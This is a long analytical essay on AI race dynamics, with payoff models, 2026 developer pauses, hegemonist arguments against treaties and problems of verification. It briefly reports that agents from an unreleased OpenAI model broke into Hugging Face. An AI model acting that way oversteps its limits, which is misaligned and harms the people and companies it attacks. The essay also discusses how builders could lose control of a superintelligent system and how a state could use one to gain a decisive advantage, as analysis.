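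| 3% | Pause | 50 | −27 |
| 3% | Race | 70 | 21.5 |
| 10% | Pause | 50 | −90 |
| 10% | Race | 0 | −45 |

At 3%, each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and expect 21.5 each, though they could have had 50 each if both had paused. At 10%, a developer prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. This is an assurance game, in which both may pause or both may race, depending on what each expects of the other.

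Trust can therefore change the outcome when the risk of catastrophe, *p*, is 10%, but not when it is 3%, however much the developer trusts its rival. If a developer believes that its rival will pause with probability *q*, pausing is the better choice when *q* is above (1 − *p*) ÷ 19*p*. The developer has to think its rival at least 82% likely to pause if the risk is 6%, 47% if it is 10%, and 21% if it is 20%.

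The same goes for verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. At 10%, a developer that knows its rival has paused would lose 50 by racing, so inspections could be enough to sustain an agreement. At 3%, it would gain 20 by cheating, so the agreement also needs penalties. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be above 40 for cheating to lose on average.

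Nobody knows the true value of *p*, so each developer acts on its own estimate. Suppose one estimates it at 3% and the other at 10%. The first will race whatever the other does. If the second knows this, it will race too, because pausing alone is worth −90 to it and racing −45. One sceptic is therefore enough to start a race that the other developer considers disastrous, and inspections would only confirm that the sceptic is racing. For the sceptic to pause, it would have to change its mind about the danger or face a penalty for racing.

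An unconditional promise to pause is unwise when a rival has not made the same promise. A promise to pause if the rival does is safer and can still support a mutual pause, so Anthropic has a good argument for making some promises conditional. But a conditional promise only helps if the rival believes it. Mowshowitz's objection is strongest here, because a company that has withdrawn one promise under competitive pressure will find it harder to persuade others that it will keep the next.

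### What a lead is worth

The example treats the two developers as equals. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models rival teams that differ in capability and are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the safety level the team chose. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

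In the model, each team also has a level of enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins. When there are two teams and each knows the other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the team behind would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.

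This is close to the reasoning in Anthropic's appendix, where the duty to delay lasts only as long as the lead. The model also suggests that rivals can improve safety by becoming less hostile, even if neither gets further ahead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team in their model learns how far its rival has come, whereas an inspector checks whether the rival is keeping an agreement, so the finding is not necessarily an argument against verification. Inspections could still do harm if the inspectors' reports revealed to each side how close the race was.

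Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more, gain more from cooperating, lose less when a rival takes advantage of them, gain less from taking advantage of a rival, or stand to lose more if everyone races.

Suppose the developers in the worked example agree beforehand that whoever wins a race will give the other a quarter of the prize. Even at a 3% risk, a lone racer now expects 45.75, less than the 50 it would get from a mutual pause. Profit-sharing has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. But the winner would have to honour the agreement, and a developer that has just won a decisive lead may be hard to force.

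### Could a few leaders agree to slow down?

President Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks it would let China get ahead, and his adviser David Sacks considers fears of existential risk exaggerated, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). In the example, Trump would be right if China were certain to race. Sacks' argument depends instead on the size of *p*. If *p* is below 5%, racing is better even against a rival that pauses.

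Pausing is sometimes the better choice. If the risk is 10% and the other side would pause too, racing loses 50. Anyone who claims that a pause always loses therefore has to show that the risk is small or that the rival will not reciprocate. The prediction about the rival can also be self-fulfilling, since two governments that each expect the other to race will both race.

People who think a few leaders could agree point out how few companies are at the frontier. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that other companies will find it hard to catch up. An agreement between two or three companies is easier to negotiate than one among twenty, and each member can watch the others more closely. If Alberto is right, Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down for a while without losing their lead. In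 the 2013 model, the lead that matters is the whole group's lead over the best outsider, so the agreement would be fragile and could last only while outsiders stayed behind.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on a safety framework for several weeks, InfoCom reports. He gave no details.

Lawyers have warned that coordination between large developers could count as restricting output, which American competition law forbids. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the government consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, while Lehane thought none was needed. A joint promise to delay models is much closer to restricting output than a joint promise to share test results.

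Smaller developers have a different worry. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, argued that the leaders' calls for stricter safety could protect their lead by letting them write the rules for the rest of the market. The calls could have this effect even if the leaders are sincere. A developer that had no part in an agreement and suspects the aim is to hold it back has little reason to join.

### The pauses of 2026

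OpenAI was the first of the two leaders to pause any work, and it did so because of its own models. In August it tested Astra, an unreleased model, and could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on them, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI stopped all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

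Later that month OpenAI announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The pause covered two weeks of the training that prepares models for release. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also kept its largest planned frontier run on hold. By then another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face.

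OpenAI had not planned for this case in much detail. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, had noted that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards for release.

OpenAI did not make these pauses conditional on anyone else's conduct, which counts against the idea that a developer will never slow down unless its rivals do. But the pauses were short or limited to particular work. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm also has reasons to stop that have little to do with a promise.

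#### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He had taken a different position in January. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) had already warned of severe risks, but Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read him as committed to racing because others would go ahead regardless.

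According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, two developments had since worried Amodei: AI was getting better at developing more advanced AI, so progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In the worked example's terms, his estimate of *p* had risen. That makes a mutual pause more attractive to him, but it does not persuade a rival whose estimate has stayed the same.

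Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give independent evaluators continuing access to its work, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked development, and democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones where they could. Anthropic could commit by itself only to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that it would be difficult to verify that authoritarian states complied with an agreement.

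For the next two months Anthropic kept releasing models. In November it announced that it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, accused the company of racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

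#### Anthropic delays a training run

Eleven days later Anthropic acted on the essay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model gains its basic abilities. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to do research on future ones. The wait is meant to slow AI's improvement of its own successors.

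Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic is using the six weeks to move staff to safety and security and to set up isolated computing clusters that make weights harder to steal. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Continuing smaller-scale research will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei also said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January.

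Anthropic's six-week delay is the closest thing so far to a real test of what happens to a developer that pauses alone. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei called the delays costly, yet Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors apparently did not expect the company to lose its place at the front in six weeks. They might react very differently to a delay of a year, and the worked example is about a pause long enough to decide who wins.

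Amodei (2026) does not expect voluntary delays to be enough, and thinks only a law can ensure that developers comply across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The essay sets out principles for American legislation, including compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders.

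### Who followed in words, and who in deeds

After Amodei's September essay, his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly expressed support, and Altman said that OpenAI would let in independent evaluators too. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between the major developers, but saw other forces still pushing them to accelerate.

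OpenAI went further in October. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* said that pacing frontier AI development would take collective action by developers, together with government measures to change their incentives and help them monitor each other. The company promised concrete proposals soon. A few hours after Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News.

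By early December, no rival had announced that it was delaying a training run because of Anthropic's delay or Amodei's call. OpenAI's August pauses came before the first essay, so they cannot have been a response to it. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. But only a few days had passed since Anthropic's delay, and a rival could have slowed down without announcing it, because outsiders cannot see when a company starts a training run. For the same reason, Anthropic's rivals mostly have to take its word that it has stopped.

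Developers do copy each other when they give up little by doing so. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Amodei on how this can work, in what Amodei calls a race to the top. According to Amodei, Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and those companies then become more interested in the practice.

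Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but doubts that it makes up for the race to build more capable models. Anthropic has to keep building very capable models to have this influence, which pushes its rivals to build them faster. The mechanism also works well for a practice that makes a company more attractive to staff, but it is much less likely to lead a rival to give up six weeks of training that could put it ahead.

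No large Chinese developer publicly said that it would slow down in response to the proposal by Anthropic's Amodei. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, as Alberto reports. On 19 November Tencent published the weights of another model, Hy4 flash, according to Techkoll, though a single release is weak evidence about the pace of Chinese research. Chinese developers had been offered little in return for slowing down. Amodei had left cooperation with China to a later step that governments would have to take, and the American president had already refused to slow down.

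## Why do advocates of dominance distrust treaties?

When Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026, it could not make any rival follow, least of all one in China. Many people who want AI to develop more slowly conclude that governments should agree on limits by treaty. Others expect a treaty to fail much as voluntary commitments do, because the parties that most need restraining will ignore it. They think only one very strong state, or a bloc of allies, could make the rest follow rules. People who hold this view can be called hegemonists, though they may not use the word themselves.

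### Who wants dominance, and who only doubts treaties

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), is the fullest statement of the view. Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024, after he raised concerns about security. According to Aalborg University, he later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, so he has a financial interest in the technology's growth.

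Aschenbrenner's argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work. He expects a state that has it to run billions of automated scientists and complete decades of military research in a few years. He compares this lead to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition had weapons twenty or thirty years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI systems start improving themselves quickly.

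Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". By the time both governments take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, he argues, both will also understand what it is worth. Each will then be tempted to break out of the treaty and race ahead before the other can respond. He wants the democracies to build a lead of about two years instead and to use part of it for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical point. He does support an agreement with China, but only once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would then offer China a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

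Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a milder version of the case in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and keep its adversaries from getting the chips they need. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that joined it, until its adversaries would rather accept the same bargain than compete. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) treat this plan and Aschenbrenner's as leading examples of the argument for a race.

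Amodei has since stopped advising the coalition to scale up quickly, though he still supports it. ChinaTalk quotes him as writing that the Chinese company DeepSeek's releases of early 2025 made export controls on chips "even more existentially important". A year later, according to The Decoder, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he called export controls and transparency laws insufficient and asked for compulsory outside tests of powerful models and a government power to block their release. Fortune (2026) reported that in July he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. His September call for a slowdown still started with developers in democracies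 and left cooperation with authoritarian governments for later.

American officials have said they want to win the AI race. In late 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach human-level AI first. In 2025 President Trump said of the race that "America is going to win it", according to *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, and in 2026 he rejected a slowdown. But none of these statements includes the rest of Aschenbrenner's argument, in which the winner uses its lead to make others follow safety rules, so they do not show that officials have any view about how to restrain the losers.

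Keegan McBride and Adam Thierer come closer to the full position. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), they argue that continued American leadership in AI, not more treaties, is the key to global AI safety. Unlike Aschenbrenner, they consider the catastrophic risks overstated. That judgement has held up poorly in at least one respect. In June 2026, Amodei argued that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown real dangers to cybersecurity, and that biological risks might soon follow.

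Some people distrust treaties without wanting anyone to dominate. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that a treaty agreed before AI becomes dangerous is nearly impossible, because no major power currently wants one enough to accept terms the others would accept. His example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which halted a naval race that was already ruinously expensive, but became possible only when the British could no longer afford the race and the Americans had little need for more ships. Leicht expects AI agreements to be similarly narrow deals made in a crisis, and he wants governments to have simple proposals ready for that moment. Others who doubt that international law can prevent a catastrophe call for a much wider search for alternatives and do not rely on an American victory.

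### Nobody can compel a powerful state

Sceptics of treaties doubt that a great power would keep a promise about AI, because a written promise by three nuclear powers did not protect Ukraine. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, and Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. That March, the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but the court could not enforce the order, and neither the United States nor Britain sent troops.

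The memorandum was a weak agreement, however. It called for consultations in a dispute but set no penalty for a breach. Ukraine also had to give up its nuclear weapons at the start, and could not take them back when Russia broke its promise. An AI agreement could avoid that problem if both sides stopped training at the same time and either could resume when the other did, though the honest side would still lose the time before it discovered the breach. Russia did face consequences for breaking its promise, since Western governments have given Ukraine large amounts of weapons and money, but the consequences were not severe enough to make Russia withdraw.

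North Korea is the other standard example. It promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when it joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but it announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Defenders of treaties reply that 21 years from joining to testing is a long time for a government that badly wanted nuclear weapons. That may give the treaty too much credit, because nobody knows how quickly North Korea would have built a bomb without it. The treaty also failed to stop Israel, India and Pakistan, which never joined it and acquired nuclear weapons.

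Nuclear nonproliferation looks much more successful when compared with what people once expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute has drafted a treaty against superintelligence, recalls in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could keep every country from building the bomb. The world greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without one. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of this despite hating each other, because neither country's leaders expected to do well out of a nuclear war.

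Aschenbrenner cites the same history in support of dominance. In his account, the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons, and the arrangement ultimately depended on American military power. He is right that power mattered, but the treaty spent its first two decades in a world with two superpowers, so it is a better precedent for a bargain between armed rivals than for dominance by one country.

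Without a world authority, every treaty is hard to enforce, even one with excellent inspections, because inspectors can report a breach but cannot end it. This matters more the faster a violator can move. Two decades of delay would be a great success for an AI treaty. But if a government that broke the treaty needed only a few months to gain a decisive advantage, the other members would have to respond much faster than anyone responded to North Korea.

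### The cheat gets ahead

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned biological weapons, but secretly ran a weapons programme called Biopreparat from the time the treaty took effect in 1975 until the early 1990s. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Western intelligence failed to detect it for most of that time. The United States complied, having already given up its own biological weapons, so the treaty left it with none while the Soviet Union built more.

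McBride and Thierer expect the same of AI treaties. They argue that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that global agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". In their view, if the United States accepted limits, others would use the time to catch up or overtake it. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) describes and rejects the current form of the argument, which is that the United States has no choice but to race because, even if it slowed its own AI development, it could not make sure that China was doing the same.

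The Soviet programme is strong evidence against treaties that rely on trust, but it is much weaker evidence about treaties with inspections, because the convention did not provide for any. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme did include inspections. Leicht says that Iran mostly complied and that Russia and China supported the deal, which makes McBride and Thierer's "never" too strong. The agreement still collapsed after the United States withdrew in 2018. Treaty partners therefore have to worry that a democracy might withdraw after an election, as well as that a dictatorship might run a secret programme.

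#### Why AI is harder to inspect than bombs

McBride and Thierer also argue that nuclear weapons inspections worked for reasons that do not apply to AI. The goal was clear, and the necessary components were rare, expensive or hard to move. To check an AI system, inspectors might need deep access to the model, its data and the company's code, which no company or government wants to give a rival.

Katzke and Futerman draw on two studies of arms control to answer this objection. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that they help its enemies. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added that this problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology has spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces. General-purpose AI has both features,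 and Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an exception. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which other states can observe from outside. No economy would depend on superintelligence yet, so inspectors would have less reason to examine ordinary businesses. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use far less compute.

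The exception has also become harder to defend because it was conceived with a distinct superintelligence project in mind. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies. If commercial models help to build their own successors, a superintelligence project may look from outside like a company improving its product. Inspectors would then have to examine ordinary commercial development, where secrets are worth the most.

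Few serious proposals ask the parties to trust each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from Yudkowsky's institute, makes verification a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other. Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would need leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes this as a reason to doubt that a slowdown will happen. Much depends on the technical question of whether anyone could find a hidden data centre.

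A country that cheats may also gain a smaller lead than the objection assumes. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. This argument applies more to companies that copy, for example by distillation, than to laboratories that make their own discoveries. A government preparing to break a treaty would presumably invest in such laboratories.

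### The winner may escape retaliation

During the Cold War, neither superpower could expect to win a nuclear war, because the country it attacked could still strike back. Fear of retaliation did more than any treaty to keep them from attacking. Superintelligence might remove that fear. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The first state to have these could disarm its rival and suffer very little damage. This scenario is speculative, and Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of science. But a government that merely thinks the scenario possible already has a motive to cheat on a treaty.

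Aschenbrenner argues that arms control lasts when neither side could gain much by cheating. The reductions that the superpowers negotiated in the 1980s left each with thousands of nuclear weapons, so secretly building more would have gained them little. If both had gone down to zero, a few hidden bombs would have given either side an overwhelming advantage. He thinks an AI treaty would be like an agreement at zero, since a secret crash programme could win everything. He counts the Washington Naval Treaty among the agreements that made a fast-changing situation less stable, whereas Leicht credits it with halting the naval arms race, at least for a while.

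Inspections only partly protect against cheating, because they must uncover a breach while there is still time to respond. The smaller the lead needed to win, the less time there is.

#### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes the race to build it irrational. If governments know about this advantage and care above all about their own survival, one that saw its rival getting close would consider the project a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles before the project was finished, and hope to keep the war small.

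They think the United States could avoid such an attack in three ways, none of them promising. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it would not be racing and there would be no need to beat it. The United States might keep its progress secret, but a project of that size is very hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, which would mean a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Better security does not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the model, the American lead disappears, and if they cannot, China has more reason to attack.

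A country that got through all this could still lose control of the system it had built. A decisive advantage requires a system that surpasses every army and every other AI before anyone can respond, and methods that controlled the previous system may not work on one so much more capable. Even if the controls held, the few people in charge of the system would have power over their fellow citizens as well as over China, and the United States might lose the democracy it was racing to protect.

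Katzke and Futerman conclude that each side would rather nobody built superintelligence. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back as long as it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, so even rather poor inspections could give it enough confidence to do so.

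The numbers are only an illustration, but the conclusion is very sensitive to them. The first row below uses Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, and each later row changes one payoff.

| Payoffs | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|
| As in their example | More than 11% |
| A lone racer gets 9 instead of 2 | More than 50% |
| The side left behind gets −20 instead of 0 | More than 72% |
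| A lone racer gets 12 instead of 2 | No likelihood is enough |

A hegemonist would dispute the original payoffs of 2 and 0. Aschenbrenner thinks that a democracy with a comfortable lead could take the time to make its AI safe, so winning alone would be worth much more than 2. He also thinks that a dictatorship with superintelligence could last forever, so being left behind would be far worse than an even race. Katzke and Futerman answer that a war or a loss of control would be just as fatal to the winner. The disagreement is about whether a visible American lead would make China negotiate or attack. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives for a first strike, and his proposed deal is partly meant to prevent a last-ditch attack.

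Another of their examples shows why good inspections could still matter late in a race. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds the system, although this endangers everyone. If inspections cut the chance of China going ahead to 5%, stopping would be the better choice.

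The argument cannot persuade people who reject its premises, as McBride and Thierer do when they play down the catastrophic risks. Katzke and Futerman can still reply that a country can lead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence. A government could keep competing in medicine, industry and ordinary military AI while agreeing not to build the one system that threatens everybody.

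Governments also act on the dangers they see, whatever the true payoffs are. When the United States sorted countries into three tiers for access to its best AI chips, it put India in the second and split the European Union between two. Leicht argues that a government that understood the stakes would have fought hard over its place, but he saw no such effort. He also expects governments to change their minds about AI several times during any long negotiation and to reopen what their officials have already settled.

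People inside the companies have become more worried. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement Amodei signed in July 2026, drew over a thousand signatures from employees of leading AI companies, according to Choussat and Khoja. Leo Gao, a signatory from OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). But the trust dilemma can end in restraint only if the leaders of the United States and China share that fear and each knows that the other does. Trump's refusal to slow down suggests that he does not share it.

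### Would anyone punish a nuclear power?

Even if inspectors catch a violator in time, the treaty's other members still have to act, and acting against a nuclear-armed one could start a war. Governments often make large threats, settle for a partial concession and call it a success. A state that has seen this may decide it can safely cheat.

Yudkowsky agrees that a treaty without force behind it would be worthless. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he says that the members must be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy fails. He imagines that North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He thinks the United States and China should tell North Korea that they are terrified and will destroy the data centre unless it is shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because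 it would not survive the consequences, but he would accept the risk that it might. He wants the threat made in very plain language because, on some accounts, Hitler in 1939 and Saddam Hussein in 1990 went to war after misreading polite diplomatic warnings.

Yudkowsky has chosen a fairly easy case, in which the violator is weak and the two strongest powers are united against it. If China or the United States were the violator, enforcement would mean one of them attacking the other, which might be strong enough to retaliate.

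Still, a hegemonist who believes in a decisive advantage cannot easily dismiss the threat as a bluff. A state that expects its rival to disarm it within months has a far stronger reason to fight than Britain or the United States had in Ukraine. Katzke and Futerman think fear of such a conflict might lead states to keep the agreement without formal enforcement.

The threat is much less believable against a small breach. Nobody will risk a nuclear war over a data centre slightly above the permitted size, or over a training run that may not have broken the rules, and a patient government could make a lot of progress through a series of such steps. A treaty would need milder penalties for small breaches. Governments can keep such penalties up for a long time, as decades of sanctions against Iran show, but sanctions work slowly, and a superintelligence project might succeed before they take effect.

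### Is a flawed treaty worse than none?

Advocates of dominance conclude that a treaty with gaps would do more harm than no treaty. They expect that the most careful developers would obey it and stop, while the states that take their obligations least seriously would continue in secret. The treaty might delay superintelligence by two years but result in a dictator controlling it. Aschenbrenner writes that such a dictator could have robot police that never mutiny and near-perfect lie detection, and could be impossible to remove.

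The choice between a race and a treaty depends on how likely and how bad each disaster is. Suppose, for illustration, that a race carries a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 10% chance that a dictatorship wins, while a treaty that some parties violate changes those chances to 12% and 15%. People who accept all these figures can still disagree about whether to sign the treaty. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should prefer it, because it lowers the total risk from 30% to 27%. But someone who considers permanent dictatorship twice as bad should prefer the race, because counting that risk double gives a total of 40 for the race and 42 for the treaty.

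Hegemonists tend to leave the risk of tyranny at home out of this calculation. If Katzke and Futerman are right that superintelligence could end American democracy too, a race carries a higher risk of dictatorship than the 10% in the example, and the treaty looks better. Amodei now shares some of this concern. He warned in June 2026 that powerful AI could help many kinds of people seize power by surprise, and that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse.

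Yudkowsky shares the hegemonists' distrust of weak agreements, but his remedy is a stronger agreement. He argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. This argument makes sense if superintelligence is certain to kill everyone and nobody can use the extra time to make it safer. If the extra time might help, even a treaty that only delays the danger has some value, and the question is again who gains most from the delay.

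### What the critique means for company promises

Hegemonists aim these arguments at treaties, but most of them count at least as heavily against voluntary commitments by companies.

| Objection | Treaty with inspections | Treaty without inspections | Company promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| No higher authority can compel the parties | Applies | Applies | A government could compel its own companies |
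| The cheat gets ahead | Applies if inspectors can miss a breach | Applies in full | Applies in full, and a rival can race without cheating |
| The winner escapes retaliation | Applies unless inspectors find the breach early | Applies in full | Applies to any state that uses the technology |
| Nobody believes the threat of punishment | Applies to nuclear powers | Applies to nuclear powers | The promises contain no threat |
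| A flawed agreement is worse than none | Depends on the gaps | More likely to be true | True if only careful companies keep their word |

A government cheating on a treaty would at least have to hide it. When an AI company pauses, a rival that never promised to pause can continue openly, and even one that did promise may be able to use a competitor clause. Yudkowsky describes what would probably happen if one company stopped. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would move to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy its unused chips.

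Companies are easier to restrain than states in one respect, because their governments can demand tests, block a release or impose a fine without starting a war. A law granting these powers would remove the first objection for every developer in the country, including those that never promised anything. It would not restrain developers abroad, whom advocates of dominance worry about most.

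## Could one dominant country restrain the others by itself?

Hegemonists want the United States to restrain laboratories in China, which US law does not govern, mainly by controlling their access to the chips they train on and the models they copy. They reject treaties because a determined government could get round them, but the same objection may apply to these controls.

### Why a leading power might keep order

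Hegemonic stability theory holds that one strong state can keep order among the rest. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the Great Depression was so deep and long because no country was stabilising the world economy. Britain was no longer strong enough to do it, and the United States was strong enough but unwilling. The political scientist Robert Gilpin made a broader argument about power and security, in which a dominant state sets the rules of the international system because it profits from them, and the order decays as its rivals catch up.

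The theory relies on a calculation about public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped pay for them. Suppose that keeping order costs 30 and is worth 100 to the world. If ten equal countries share the benefit, each gets 10, and none will pay 30 alone. If one country is so large that it gets 40, it can pay the full 30 and still gain 10, while the others pay nothing.

Robert Keohane replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that countries can cooperate without a dominant power. He granted that such a power makes it easier to set up international institutions, but thought the institutions could outlast its dominance. They let governments see what the others are doing, make new agreements easier to reach, and give each government a reputation it has reason to protect.

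Keohane wrote mainly about trade, money and oil, where a country that has been cheated can retaliate the next year. Hegemonists argue that retaliation would be impossible once a rival had superintelligence. But Kindleberger and Gilpin give them little support. They argued that the leader keeps order because it gains the most from order, whereas the leader in AI may gain even more from racing, since it is the most likely to win. They also assumed that the leader can make others comply, and the record of American controls shows how far that is true.

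### Withholding chips

American companies design the best AI chips, and since 2022 the American government has restricted their export to China. The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, puts Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of the best from China's Huawei. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI.)

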